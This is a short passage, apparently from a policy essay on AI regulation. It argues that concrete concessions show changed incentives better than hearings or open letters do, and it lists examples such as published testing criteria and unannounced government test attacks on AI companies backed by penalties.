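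Concessions by politicians and companies would be evidence that their incentives had changed, whereas more hearings and open letters would show only that the subject had become popular. The White House could publish the criteria for its testing framework or accept a law that limits its discretion. Democrats could agree to override state laws in return for a fixed minimum level of security. An AI company could support unannounced government test attacks, with penalties if it failed to fix the weaknesses they revealed. Congress could fund inspectors in the same year that it created their duties.
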